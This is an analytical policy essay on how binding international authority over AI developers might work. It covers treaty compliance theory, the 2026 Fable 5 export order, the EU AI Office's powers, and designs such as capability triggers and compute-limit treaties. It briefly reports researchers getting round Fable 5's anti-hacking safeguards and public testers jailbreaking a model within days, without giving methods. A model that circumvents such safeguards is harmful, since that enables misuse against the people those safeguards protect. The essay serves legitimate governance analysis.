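Researchers have long disagreed about why states keep their international promises. Chayes and Chayes, who belong to what others call the managerial school, think governments seldom break treaties deliberately. They attribute most apparent violations to ambiguous wording, to a lack of the staff, money or control needed to do what was promised, or to the time that changes take. They therefore favour clearer rules, assistance and openness over sanctions, which they consider expensive, hard to organise and usable only by powerful states against weaker ones.

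The ozone treaty's early years fit this account. Four years after it was signed, only about half of its members had fully reported their CFC consumption. Most of the others were developing countries that needed technical help to do so. Some non-compliance is also tolerable in this view, much as police ignore drivers slightly over the speed limit. In the 1980s the United States accused the Soviet Union of building a radar at Krasnoyarsk in breach of their missile-defence treaty. The treaty remained in force through years of argument, and the Soviet Union eventually admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar.

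Downs and colleagues, who defend the enforcement school, accept that compliance is usually high but think it proves little, because states tend to sign treaties they can easily keep. A better measure is what they call a treaty's depth, which is how far it makes states depart from what they would otherwise have done. Counting compliance alone can mislead. Chayes and Chayes mention that members of the whaling convention kept fully within their quotas, but the whale population still crashed because the quotas were too high.

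In a model by Downs and colleagues, two countries in a prisoner's dilemma start with tariffs of 100% and agree to reduce them. The threat of retaliation for two periods is enough to deter cheating on a 5% cut. A deeper cut needs the threat of longer retaliation, and even a threat to retaliate forever can support a cut of only about 37%. If the countries cannot punish each other for long, they will sign a shallow agreement and comply with it fully.

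Oil tankers are the best real example. From 1954 to 1978, international rules limited how much oil ships could discharge at sea, but discharges were three to 30 times the legal limit. Governments then required tankers to carry separate ballast tanks, and almost every owner complied, even though the tanks cost money and reduced cargo space. A missing tank is much easier to see than a discharge in mid-ocean, which supports the managerial school's emphasis on openness. But ports could also detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, costing the operator about $20,000 a day.

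Neither school explains all five fields. Chayes and Chayes are right about much of the health record. By the original deadline in 2012, only about one country in five said it had the systems the regulations require for detecting and handling outbreaks, and threatening the others would not have given them laboratories. Their account also fits the poorer members of the ozone treaty and the Western export controls that Iraq evaded.

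Iraq's secret programme and Canada's exit from Kyoto fit the enforcement account better, since neither country had misread its obligations. FATF also fits it better, because many of the governments it asked to change criminal law and open up secretive banks did so only when refusal became expensive. The ozone agreement partly supports both accounts, because its members offered help to poorer countries while threatening outsiders with a trade ban.

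Downs and colleagues do think, however, that new technology, changing prices and new ideas have produced more cooperation than dispute settlement and enforcement combined. But governments know less about how to bring about such changes on purpose. Ozone-safe chemicals and cheap solar panels support the researchers' point about technology and prices.

### How far the comparisons reach AI

A few companies build the most capable AI models, just as a few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs. That makes the ozone comparison more useful, since governments can regulate most of an industry through a few firms. But the CFC makers could sell a substitute, while an AI company has nothing equally profitable to sell in place of a more capable model, unless researchers find ways to make such models safe at little extra cost.

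The comparison with FATF is also stronger because few countries and companies supply the advanced chips and large data centres that AI developers need. Those suppliers could refuse customers who ignore safety rules. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews a proposal called "Chips for Peace" that would share AI's benefits with cooperating states and restrict supplies to others, much as the ozone treaty combined a fund with trade bans. Such an arrangement could put pressure on a smaller state, but it would have much less influence over the United States, whose companies design most of the chips, or China, which is building its own.

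AI changes much faster than any of these fields. Even the ozone treaty's shortcut normally takes about a year from formal proposal to binding limit, because it requires six months' notice before the vote and a six-month wait after official notice of the result. If the length of software tasks that AI can complete keeps doubling every four to seven months, AI could complete tasks three to eight times as long by the end of that year. A similar procedure for AI would need much shorter notice periods or limits that tighten automatically.

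AI has military value, which makes the nuclear comparison stronger and the ozone and climate comparisons weaker. Governments did not expect CFCs to give them a military advantage. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy under the Baruch Plan, and the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve an American advantage. One of the studies Hatz reviews argues that the NPT became possible only once both superpowers were vulnerable and wanted to stop the weapons from spreading further. If so, the United States and China might first have to reach a similar position on AI, and shared science could help them recognise it. The NPT also let five states keep their weapons, so it is a poor model for restraining the countries that lead in AI.

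Secrecy may be the largest obstacle. Anyone with the right instruments can measure CFCs in the air, whatever the producing country reports, but a secret training run leaves no such trace. Pouget and colleagues note that AI companies closely guard much of the crucial data. In this respect AI is more like the first weeks of an outbreak, when outsiders depend for information on the people with the most reason to withhold it. Large data centres use a lot of power and are hard to hide, but an inspector outside one cannot tell what the computers are doing.

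Software is also easy to copy, which weakens the nuclear comparison most. An IAEA inspector can weigh the plutonium in a store and notice if some is missing. A thief who copies an AI model leaves the original in place, and once a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, nobody can count the copies or recall them. Health officials have the same problem with a virus that has begun to spread, which is one reason their rules require a warning within 24 hours.

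## What only an institution with power to act can do

A scientific body can tell a government that an AI model is dangerous, but someone else has to act on the warning. Five tasks require an institution that can overrule a party who objects: obtaining information that its holder wants to withhold, stopping or delaying an activity, deterring a party that gains by breaking a rule, deciding while experts still disagree, and dividing costs. The recent evidence comes almost entirely from national governments and the EU, because no global body has such powers over AI.

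### Information a developer would rather keep

Scientists can read published research, test models on sale and ask companies for other information. In its July 2026 report, the UN Panel found that AI companies largely design the safety tests for their own models. The law requires some disclosures, but government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. Assurance that AI models are safe therefore depends largely on developers' goodwill, whereas outside assessors check medicines and aircraft.

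A company with a reassuring test result has every reason to publish it, so silence suggests a bad result, but only weakly unless outsiders know which tests the company ran. Suppose 20 models in 100 have a dangerous ability, and companies test half of all models but publish only reassuring results. The public would hear nothing about 60 models, the 50 that nobody tested and the ten that failed. Twenty of those 60 would be dangerous, so silence would raise the estimated risk only from 20% to 33%. A regulator that could demand the companies' records would find ten of the dangerous models, and one that could also order accurate tests would find the other ten.

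The EU's AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, can do both. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to require documents from a developer and, if these are not enough, evaluate the model, with access to the source code if necessary. A developer that refuses or supplies misleading information can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to meet the underlying duties. After the Hugging Face breach, the UN Panel could only discuss what OpenAI and others had disclosed, whereas the AI Office can compel answers in its investigation.

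American officials have weaker tools. The National Security Agency (NSA) wants access to all AI models, but the testing programme is voluntary, and the agency's deputy director did not say which companies take part (DiMolfetta, 2026). Two federal bills, the AI Incident Reporting Act and the FRONTIER Act, have stalled in Congress, according to Lee and Hedlin. Many other governments are no better equipped. The World Internet Conference found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it examined had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near-misses.

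### An order and two requests

Scientists can recommend a pause, although the UN Panel's mandate bars it from doing so, and a company may agree to one. Events in the United States in 2026 made clear the difference between asking for a pause and ordering one.

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order under which AI companies could voluntarily show the government their most advanced models before release. Ten days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Researchers at Amazon had reportedly found a way round the safeguards that kept Fable 5 from helping with hacking. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, Anthropic may have had as little as 90 minutes to comply. It could not reliably check its users' nationality,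 so it switched off both models for everyone.

According to David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, officials first asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and the company refused (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). If Sacks is right, Anthropic refused a request and then obeyed an order about the same problem. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) does not mention an earlier request. The company wrote that it disagreed with the decision but was complying with a "legal directive".

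Commerce revoked the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert. In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. The company restored Fable 5 on 1 July, but Mythos 5 stayed limited to approved American organisations.

The government made a request in a case that may have been more serious. VandeHei's *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and, to a lesser extent, Google told officials they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration asked the laboratories to pause this work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*, which summarises other outlets, adds that the NSA wanted only small teams to do such research,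 in close coordination with the agency.

On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they had restricted access to their findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause, and they cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

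A third case falls between these two. In late June OpenAI limited its new model GPT-5.6 to a small group of American companies at the government's request, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026).

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 | Cryptography research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government's tool | Export-control order | Request | Request |
| Object | Models already released | Model awaiting wide release | Research inside companies |
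| Response | Anthropic withdrew both the same day | OpenAI limited access for two weeks | Two laboratories restricted access to findings but announced no pause |
| Could outsiders check? | Yes, because customers lost access | Mostly | No |

The order left Anthropic no lawful way to keep serving foreign customers, while the laboratories could choose how much of the cryptography request to meet. But the cases differ in more than legal force. The laboratories shared the NSA's aim of keeping the weaknesses from attackers, whereas Anthropic thought the June order was a mistake. The joint statement also does not prove that the research continued, because a company can stop work without telling anyone. And the laboratories may have given the NSA much of what it wanted by keeping the findings within a small group.

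A request also carries more weight when an order could follow. OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 two weeks after Commerce had shown what it could do to Anthropic, so its cooperation is poor evidence that requests work on their own. The Center for American Progress calls the American system "voluntary" in name only. According to Reporter.gr, a White House official told CNBC that the companies still decide when and how widely to release their models, but VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models. The UN Panel and the testing network cannot back their requests with the threat of an order.

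Even an order has limited reach. The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that on 16 July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which overtook Fable 5 on a major coding leaderboard, and promised to publish the full model for download. The Commerce Department had no comparable way to make Moonshot withdraw it. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) notes that developers lose control of a model once they publish it. An international authority would therefore also need the power to act before publication.

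### Making a broken promise unprofitable

Some parties understand a danger perfectly well and still gain by ignoring it. A scientific body can make it more likely that others notice, which may embarrass the offender. To deter someone who can live with embarrassment, an authority needs a penalty large enough that

q × F > G,

where q is the chance that it detects and punishes the breach, F is the penalty and G is what the offender gains.

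For a developer with an annual turnover of €40 billion, the EU's maximum fine would be €1.2 billion. If the developer sees a one in four chance of paying it, the fine deters only breaches worth less than €300 million. California's SB 53 caps its penalty at $1 million per violation, which at the same odds deters only breaches worth less than $250,000. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and losing European customers could cost more than the fine. Better tests and incident reports raise the chance that a developer is penalised, but they deter almost nobody if the penalty is close to zero.

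F is close to zero in the accord that Trump signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the four layers of control the signatories agreed to. Each developer is to monitor its models during training and use, including for unintended hacking. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent board committee ensures that the company fixes any problems.

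Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. The accord contains no penalties and leaves open who will choose the auditors and what standards they will apply, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets no common testing method. Companies also don't have to tell a regulator what the auditors find.

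The accord could still help. A careless company might learn of a fault from its auditor, and a board that receives a damning report will find it hard to claim ignorance later. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. But a company that would gain from rushing a release can pick a lenient auditor, and its rivals know it can. Lee and Hedlin would have an industry body or a government agency select and pay the auditors. The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to write the measures into law.

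States are harder to deter than companies. The EU cannot fine the American or Chinese government for racing to develop AI, and its AI Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

### Deciding while experts disagree

A panel of experts can describe a disagreement precisely, including how many of its members hold each view, but it cannot decide for everyone else what to do while the disagreement lasts.

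The experts disagreed about how dangerous the weakness in Fable 5 was. Sacks compared it to giving people a working cyber weapon. Anthropic replied that testers had used it only to find a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could find without any trick. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders made a similar point in an open letter. A panel would have needed time and written evidence, and the government had given Anthropic only a verbal account. But the model had to be either on or off during the dispute, and if Commerce had waited, it would have stayed on sale because Anthropic had decided to keep selling it.

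If an official stops a model whenever the chance of serious danger reaches 20%, four out of five stops of models exactly at that threshold will prove unnecessary. Those stops can still be sensible if the danger is large enough, but they make the procedure for lifting an order nearly as important as the power to issue one. Fable 5, for example, was unavailable for 19 days.

Opponents of binding authority say an institution that holds it can act on bad science, or keep enforcing a rule after the science has changed. The Fable case supports them. Anthropic argued that no company can currently make a model immune to such tricks, and that applying the same standard to every developer would halt nearly all new frontier models. If that is right, the order rested on a technical standard nobody could meet. A scientific panel can correct a mistake in its next report without having taken a product away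 from hundreds of millions of people. This objection stands, because expiry dates and a duty to give reasons would end such errors sooner but would not prevent them.

Critics also say that authorities are slow, but how slow depends on whether the institution already exists. Commerce acted within hours under a law from 2018. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024 and could not enforce the rules on general-purpose models until August 2026. Governments would probably take longer to create a new international body, and several generations of models would appear while they negotiated. The objection is therefore strong against relying on a future institution for today's risks, but weak against giving emergency powers to one that already works.

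### Who pays for caution

Suppose a shared programme for testing models costs $100 million a year and saves each of 20 countries $10 million. The countries together save $200 million, but none would pay for the programme alone, and each does best if the other 19 pay. If a treaty obliges each to contribute $5 million, every country comes out $5 million ahead.

Scientists can estimate those costs and benefits, but they cannot collect the money. The UN Panel reported that 118 countries, mostly poorer ones, take no part in the main discussions of AI governance. It suggested that pooled financing might help, including a Global Fund on AI that the Secretary-General has proposed. By contrast, the UN can bill its members for its regular budget, and although some still pay late, a country that falls two years behind can lose its vote in the General Assembly.

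Without such a rule, governments divide the cost of testing unevenly. American developers released 59 notable models in 2025 and British developers released one, according to Lee and Hedlin. But the American government's testing institute has an annual budget of $15 million, while the British one has nearly $90 million. British taxpayers therefore pay for much of the research on risks from American products, and other governments benefit from what the British institute publishes.

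An authority can also harm people who had no say in its decisions. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that the June order barred cyber defenders in partner countries and foreign staff of American companies from using the models. Those defenders lost tools that could have helped them find weaknesses before attackers did.

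### When power is legitimate

Allen Buchanan, a philosopher, and Robert Keohane, one of the political scientists behind the legalization measure, set out a widely used account of legitimacy in 2006. They argued that a legitimate international institution has a right to rule, which gives others reason to comply even with decisions they dislike. In their view, government consent is not enough, because some governments do not represent their people and weak states may have little choice. The institution must also avoid serious injustice, do better than the feasible alternatives, follow its own rules and give outsiders enough information to judge it.

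For AI, these ideas suggest five practical conditions. The June order met few of them, and the EU's enforcement powers meet more.

| Condition | June 2026 export-control order | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Congress passed the export law but no licensing system for AI | The European Parliament and member governments adopted the AI Act |
| Accountability | An unpublished letter | The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine |
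| Fair procedure | No published criteria | The developer sees preliminary findings and can reply before a fine |
| Competence | Officials had helped to test Fable's safeguards, but the two sides disputed the danger | Can run evaluations or appoint independent experts to do so |
| Voice for others | None for foreign governments or users | None for states outside the EU |

Consent was the weakest point in June. The executive order had expressly ruled out compulsory licensing, and the R Street Institute described the order against Anthropic as just such a system. Rozenshtein explains that Commerce probably relied on a rule that treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner as an export. It is far from clear that using a model over the internet counts. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought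 existing law did not cover it. The Harvard Law Review also found the export rules a strained legal basis for the order.

Accountability suffered because the government explained so little. *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (Heath, 2026) argues that the June executive order relies on broad discretion and tries to avoid ordinary rulemaking. The government has also kept the resulting framework secret. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes that outsiders do not know which models the framework covers or whether it stops developers from sharing models with other governments. If it does, it could cut off the institutes that the United States tests models with.

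National security does not require this much secrecy. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) accepts that governments may review powerful models before release, but asks for published thresholds, time limits, clear outcomes and someone accountable for the decision. Export officials have long published the encryption strength or processor speed at which their rules apply, while keeping their assessment methods classified. They could do the same for AI by naming the capabilities that trigger a review.

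Anthropic's response suggests that companies may accept such power if it is used fairly. The company said the government should be able to block unsafe models under a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts. It obeyed the June order but said the order failed that test, which it had a commercial interest in saying.

The same case supports the objection that governments will abuse the power. Months earlier, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let its models be used for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the June order, and Just Security noted that it was unclear why the government had singled out Anthropic's models. This does not prove that officials acted from spite, since the Amazon finding gave them another reason, but without published criteria,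 nobody outside the government could tell which reason was behind the order.

Capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees, is just as real a danger. In May, Trump postponed signing an earlier version of the executive order hours before the ceremony, after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and Sacks had each spoken to him (Görgen 2026, *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*). That draft was also voluntary, but it would have given the government access to models for 90 days before launch. The version he signed in June cut this to 30. Companies have even more influence over a voluntary scheme, because they can refuse to join. Capture is therefore a better argument for independent regulators and open records than for leaving matters to the companies.

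States that build no frontier models need a voice for practical as well as moral reasons. At a G7 lunch in June with Trump and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, President Macron of France warned about American power to "turn off the switch" overnight. He said doing so would hurt both the economies that build on American AI and the American companies. Some of these states also have leverage. The UN Panel points out that single companies, including the Dutch firm ASML and Taiwan's TSMC, hold at least 80% of the world market for certain steps in making advanced chips. An authority that ignored their governments would lose some of its best means of enforcement.

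### Experts in the place of legislators

Voters cannot remove the members of the UN Panel, and companies cannot appeal their findings. That is acceptable while the members only report, since readers are free to disagree. If governments treated the findings as rules, 40 scientists would be choosing how much danger and expense other people must accept. Those people would have good reason to object even if every finding were correct.

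They would also try to control the experts. Before the UN Panel had published anything, the United States complained that it threatened national authority. In June 2026, days after Trump signed the executive order, White House officials told the US testing institute to stop publishing its assessments of models, according to the Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The institute had been the main federal body testing models before release. Some officials thought its critics wanted more say over those tests.

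The institute had no independent mandate to protect it. In April the White House had asked its new head, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign days into the job. The institute could still publish at least some findings, since the National Law Review cites a July assessment it made of a Chinese model. But officials had a strong motive to interfere once its results might influence which products reached the market.

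The auditors under the White House accord could end up in a similar position. With no common standard, each auditor will have to decide how much risk is acceptable, though the public has given them no authority to decide that. If one is strict, companies can look for another auditor.

### National law and voluntary work

National law may be enough for many risks. One government got two models switched off around the world within hours by sending a letter, and the EU can fine American companies that sell there. Several governments reacted quickly after Anthropic revealed an earlier Mythos model's hacking ability in April 2026. The newsletter techieray reports that the European Commission relied on cybersecurity duties already in EU law and supported a staged release, while Japan and South Korea set up special groups. An international order might add little when a capable regulator has legal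 power over the developer and the harm would fall on the regulator's own citizens.

That argument weakens when the regulator's country profits from the risk while other countries bear it, or when two governments are racing and each suspects the other. It also offers little to a country with no leverage over any developer. The objection that national law suffices therefore holds for product safety within large markets, but it fails for rivalry between the states that host the leading companies.

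The strongest reason to keep some international work voluntary is that it keeps rivals talking. The United States voted against the UN Panel's members but has stayed in the testing network, and it agreed to exchange incident warnings with China without accepting any duty that others can enforce. If the network could punish its members, the United States might well leave, and other governments would lose a useful source of technical knowledge. This is a valid reason to keep enforcement out of the scientific bodies, but it does not rule out enforcement elsewhere.

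The Brussels Times reported that in November 2026 UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to agree by the following year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent and credible oversight. The United States and China host most of the leading AI developers. Either country could decline to join, and the overseers would then have no power over its government.

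## How scientific findings can be tied to binding decisions

Scientists can influence binding decisions without making them if a law or treaty sets out in advance what happens when they report a particular finding. The ozone treaty works this way for a short list of chemicals. People have proposed several designs for AI, and parts of some already exist. Each design needs someone to measure the danger, someone to confirm the measurement and someone to decide what to do about it. Several of the proposals don't specify how appeals would work, so some entries in the appeals column come from similar institutions in other fields.

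| Design | Who measures | Who certifies | Who decides | Who may appeal | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework treaty | Expert panels | The panels, in a joint report | Member states, by a large majority | Nobody, but an outvoted state can leave | Tighter limits for every member |
| Capability trigger | A testing laboratory | A government institute | A regulator | The developer, to a court | Extra safeguards, a delay or a withdrawal |
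| Certified countries | Auditors who visit national regulators | An international AI organisation | Each trading partner | A government that fails its audit | Limits on trade in AI products and chips |
| Conditional market access | The developer and outside evaluators | The evaluators | The regulator of each market | The developer, to that market's courts | Permission to sell, or exclusion |
| Treaty limiting frontier AI | Inspectors and intelligence agencies | A technical body | A council led by the US and China | A member, in the council; it can also leave | Sanctions, loss of chips or forcible disruption |

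A framework treaty requires the least of governments at the start, because they accept general duties first and set limits as the evidence improves. The Council of Europe's AI convention could be the starting point, but amendments to it take effect only after every party accepts them. One government could therefore block a change, whereas the ozone treaty's members can pass one by a two-thirds vote. The parties could instead write a separate protocol for frontier models, which would bind only the states that joined it.

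### A test that triggers a duty

With a capability trigger, legislators decide before a model is tested what must happen if it shows a given capability. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to define the level at which a model's risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. A law could make these promises binding, but it would have to allow for mistakes in testing.

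If 100 of 1,000 new models are dangerous, and a test is right 90% of the time for dangerous and safe models alike, the test will flag 90 of the dangerous models and 90 of the 900 safe ones. Half of its alarms will therefore be false, and it will also clear ten dangerous models.

| Rule for stopping a model | Dangerous models stopped | Dangerous models missed | Safe models stopped | Share of stops that are mistaken |
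|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test raises an alarm | 90 | 10 | 90 | 50% |
| Two independent tests both raise an alarm | 81 | 19 | 9 | 10% |
| Either of two independent tests raises an alarm | 99 | 1 | 171 | 63% |
| Two tests that share faults both raise an alarm | About 86 | About 14 | About 50 | 37% |
| One test raises an alarm and the developer loses an appeal | 81 | 19 | 18 | 18% |

A second test removes most of the false alarms if its errors are independent of the first test's, but it nearly doubles the number of dangerous models that get through. If the second test simply repeats the first result half the time (fourth row), as might happen when two institutes use the same faulty software, it helps much less. The last row covers the case where every developer appeals, and reviewers with access to the full records release 80% of the safe models and 10% of the dangerous ones.

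The figures also depend on how common dangerous models are. If only ten of the 1,000 models were dangerous, the single test would raise nine correct alarms and 99 false ones, so 92% of alarms would be false. Regulators can lower this share by testing only the models most likely to be dangerous, and the amount of computation used in training is a reasonable first filter.

Whether to stop a model that has an even chance of being dangerous depends on how much worse it is to release a dangerous model than to stop a safe one. Of the 820 models that pass the single test, 810 are safe and ten are dangerous, so if releasing a dangerous model is more than 81 times as bad as stopping a safe one, regulators should stop all 820. Scientists can estimate the error rates, but choosing the ratio is a judgement about other people's safety and money.

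Someone has to answer for that judgement. If the law makes the stop automatic, the legislators who wrote it made the choice, and voters can remove them. If an official has discretion, the official should have to give reasons that a court can examine. Otherwise officials can say they only followed the test, and the developers of 90 safe models have nobody to hold responsible.

Legislators also have to decide whether a flagged model can stay on the market during an appeal. If every developer of a flagged model appeals and each case takes 30 days, keeping the models off the market would make the 90 safe ones unavailable for a combined 2,700 days, while leaving them on sale would expose the public to the 90 dangerous ones for the same combined time.

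### Certifying countries

A regulator can apply a trigger only to developers in its jurisdiction. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposes extending oversight to other countries through an International AI Organization, created by governments, that would certify whole jurisdictions. National regulators would license companies and models, and auditors would check whether each country's oversight met an agreed minimum.

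The organisation's members would impose the penalties. They would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries specialised chips. Trager and colleagues suggest that certification could require these trade rules, so a country that kept trading freely with an uncertified one might lose its own certificate.

Aviation offers a rough example of technical findings tied to binding decisions. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, sets safety standards, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) assesses whether other countries' regulators meet them. In May 2021 the FAA downgraded Mexico's rating, which did not require proof that any particular Mexican aircraft was unsafe. Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones until Mexico regained its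 earlier rating in September 2023.

An import ban would be harder to define for AI than for flights, because engineers may have used an AI model while designing almost any product. Many countries would also fail an honest audit at first, since few have the staff to test advanced models. Unless they got help before the deadline, as poorer countries did under the ozone treaty, certification would mostly shut them out. As with money laundering, the members would find it easier to punish a small country than the United States or China.

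### Conditions for selling in a market

Governments could instead set conditions for each company, without creating a new organisation. According to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*, President Macron of France argued in November 2026 that access to markets should depend on agreeing to the principles of the Paris Call, a declaration on AI safety that governments and companies had signed two weeks earlier.

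A company can easily agree to the principles, so much depends on whether it must also show that it follows them. To check compliance, a regulator would need powers like those the EU has under its AI Act. Excluding a company would also do little to restrict a model that anyone can download.

The condition could also start a trade dispute. In August 2025, Trump threatened tariffs and chip export limits on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. A small country acting alone would probably give in to such a threat, but a group of large markets might not.

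### A treaty to limit frontier AI

The most demanding design would limit AI development itself. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴, but would still let anyone use existing models. Scher and colleagues drafted it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction.

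The upper limit on training computation is a tenth of the EU's threshold for extra duties. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, used about four times the limit. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody knows how much training would produce dangerous abilities, and they think setting the limit too high would be much worse than setting it too low.

Verification would start with AI chips. Intelligence agencies and police would locate existing chips through sales records, power use, whistleblowers and inspections, and officials would track new ones from the factory. Owners of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the monitored chips to check whether they were running existing models or training new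 ones. Tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips might later replace some inspections.

Under the 16-chip rule, a small hidden group of chips could evade the approval requirement fairly easily but not the ban. If each chip performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 of them would take roughly a week to reach 10²² operations and roughly two years to reach 10²⁴. Ten such groups working together could break the ban in about ten weeks, so inspectors would need to find most of them.

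Because better algorithms would weaken the limit, the draft treaty also bans some research, and inspectors would enforce this ban through interviews and whistleblowers. This is probably the treaty's weakest part, because researchers can work out better training methods on a whiteboard, and that is harder to monitor than H100 chips, which are expensive, specialised and available from only a few suppliers.

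A council made up at first of the United States and China would govern the treaty, since no limit would work without them. With only two members, each could presumably block the other. Other countries would have to accept limits on their own research without having a vote at first. The coalition could impose sanctions on a country that refused and, as a last resort, disrupt its AI development. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not exist, and that adopting it would mean giving up benefits of AI and America's lead.

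### How the limits would end

A treaty that limits AI also has to set out when its members may lift the limits, and they would depend heavily on scientists in deciding this. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) examined eight earlier treaties and treaty systems, mostly on weapons and the environment. None set conditions for ending the whole agreement once it had achieved its purpose. Most dealt only with a state leaving early, as the United States did in 2002 when it withdrew from a treaty on missile defence.

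The draft by Scher and colleagues names such conditions, including an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work, strong controls on misuse, and a global AI project under international monitoring. They expect that meeting these conditions could take decades. A panel of experts could judge whether a consensus existed, but Finke thinks governments would resist giving the panel the final say. One government may worry more about unemployment and another about extinction, and both may be more or less cautious than the experts.

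Conditions that are easier to check can be misleading. Finke describes an AI system that testers attacked for 3,000 hours but never got to produce harmful output in all ten test cases. When the developer opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. If the closed test had been the condition for lifting a limit, governments would have lifted the limit too early. A condition based on the absence of incidents could instead keep a limit in place too long, since someone who wanted to keep it could cause an incident.

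Finke therefore recommends that the limits start at once, while a new organisation spends up to five years proposing conditions for relaxing them. The member states would have to accept those conditions. If they could not agree, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end. A member could leave earlier because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken roughly that long, so members would have time to respond if an outsider began to catch up.

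The two proposals differ in what happens when governments can't agree. Under Finke's proposal, the limits eventually lapse unless the members renew them, which favours whoever wants to resume development. The draft treaty keeps its limits in place until its conditions are met, so it favours whoever wants the limits to continue. A state that trusts scientists to reach a clear answer within five years should not mind much which rule applies. But nobody can promise a clear answer by then, so negotiators would probably fight harder over which rule to adopt than over the wording of the conditions.

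### What governments said in late 2026

News agencies described the September appeal by leaders of more than 20 countries as a demand for binding safety measures. The text in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) does not contain the word "binding". It lists 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission, including Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore, but not the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan or India.

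The signatories want companies to develop safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing", but don't say whether laws or the companies would require the tests. They also ask UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. Under this wording, the institution would have no power to stop a model. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). However, the IAEA can also refer states to the Security Council.

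Trump's speech the next day ruled out most of the designs that would bind the United States. He rejected a "globalist scheme" and said of AI, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in" (Global Times, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026). He did not rule out American rules or deals between governments, such as the incident channel with China, but he could hardly accept a treaty that sent foreign inspectors into American data centres.

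Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) reproduces the full text of the Paris Call, which goes further than the September appeal in some ways. Signatories promise to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format. Developers promise mechanisms to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use, but the text does not specify who could order a shutdown. They will support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk".

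Its strongest clause commits signatories to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards established or recognized by competent national authorities". A government could use this clause to support a capability trigger in its own law, but the clause adds little in a country that has set no standards. The text contains no sanctions or timetable, and its signatories agreed only to explore whether a cooperation mechanism for incidents would help.

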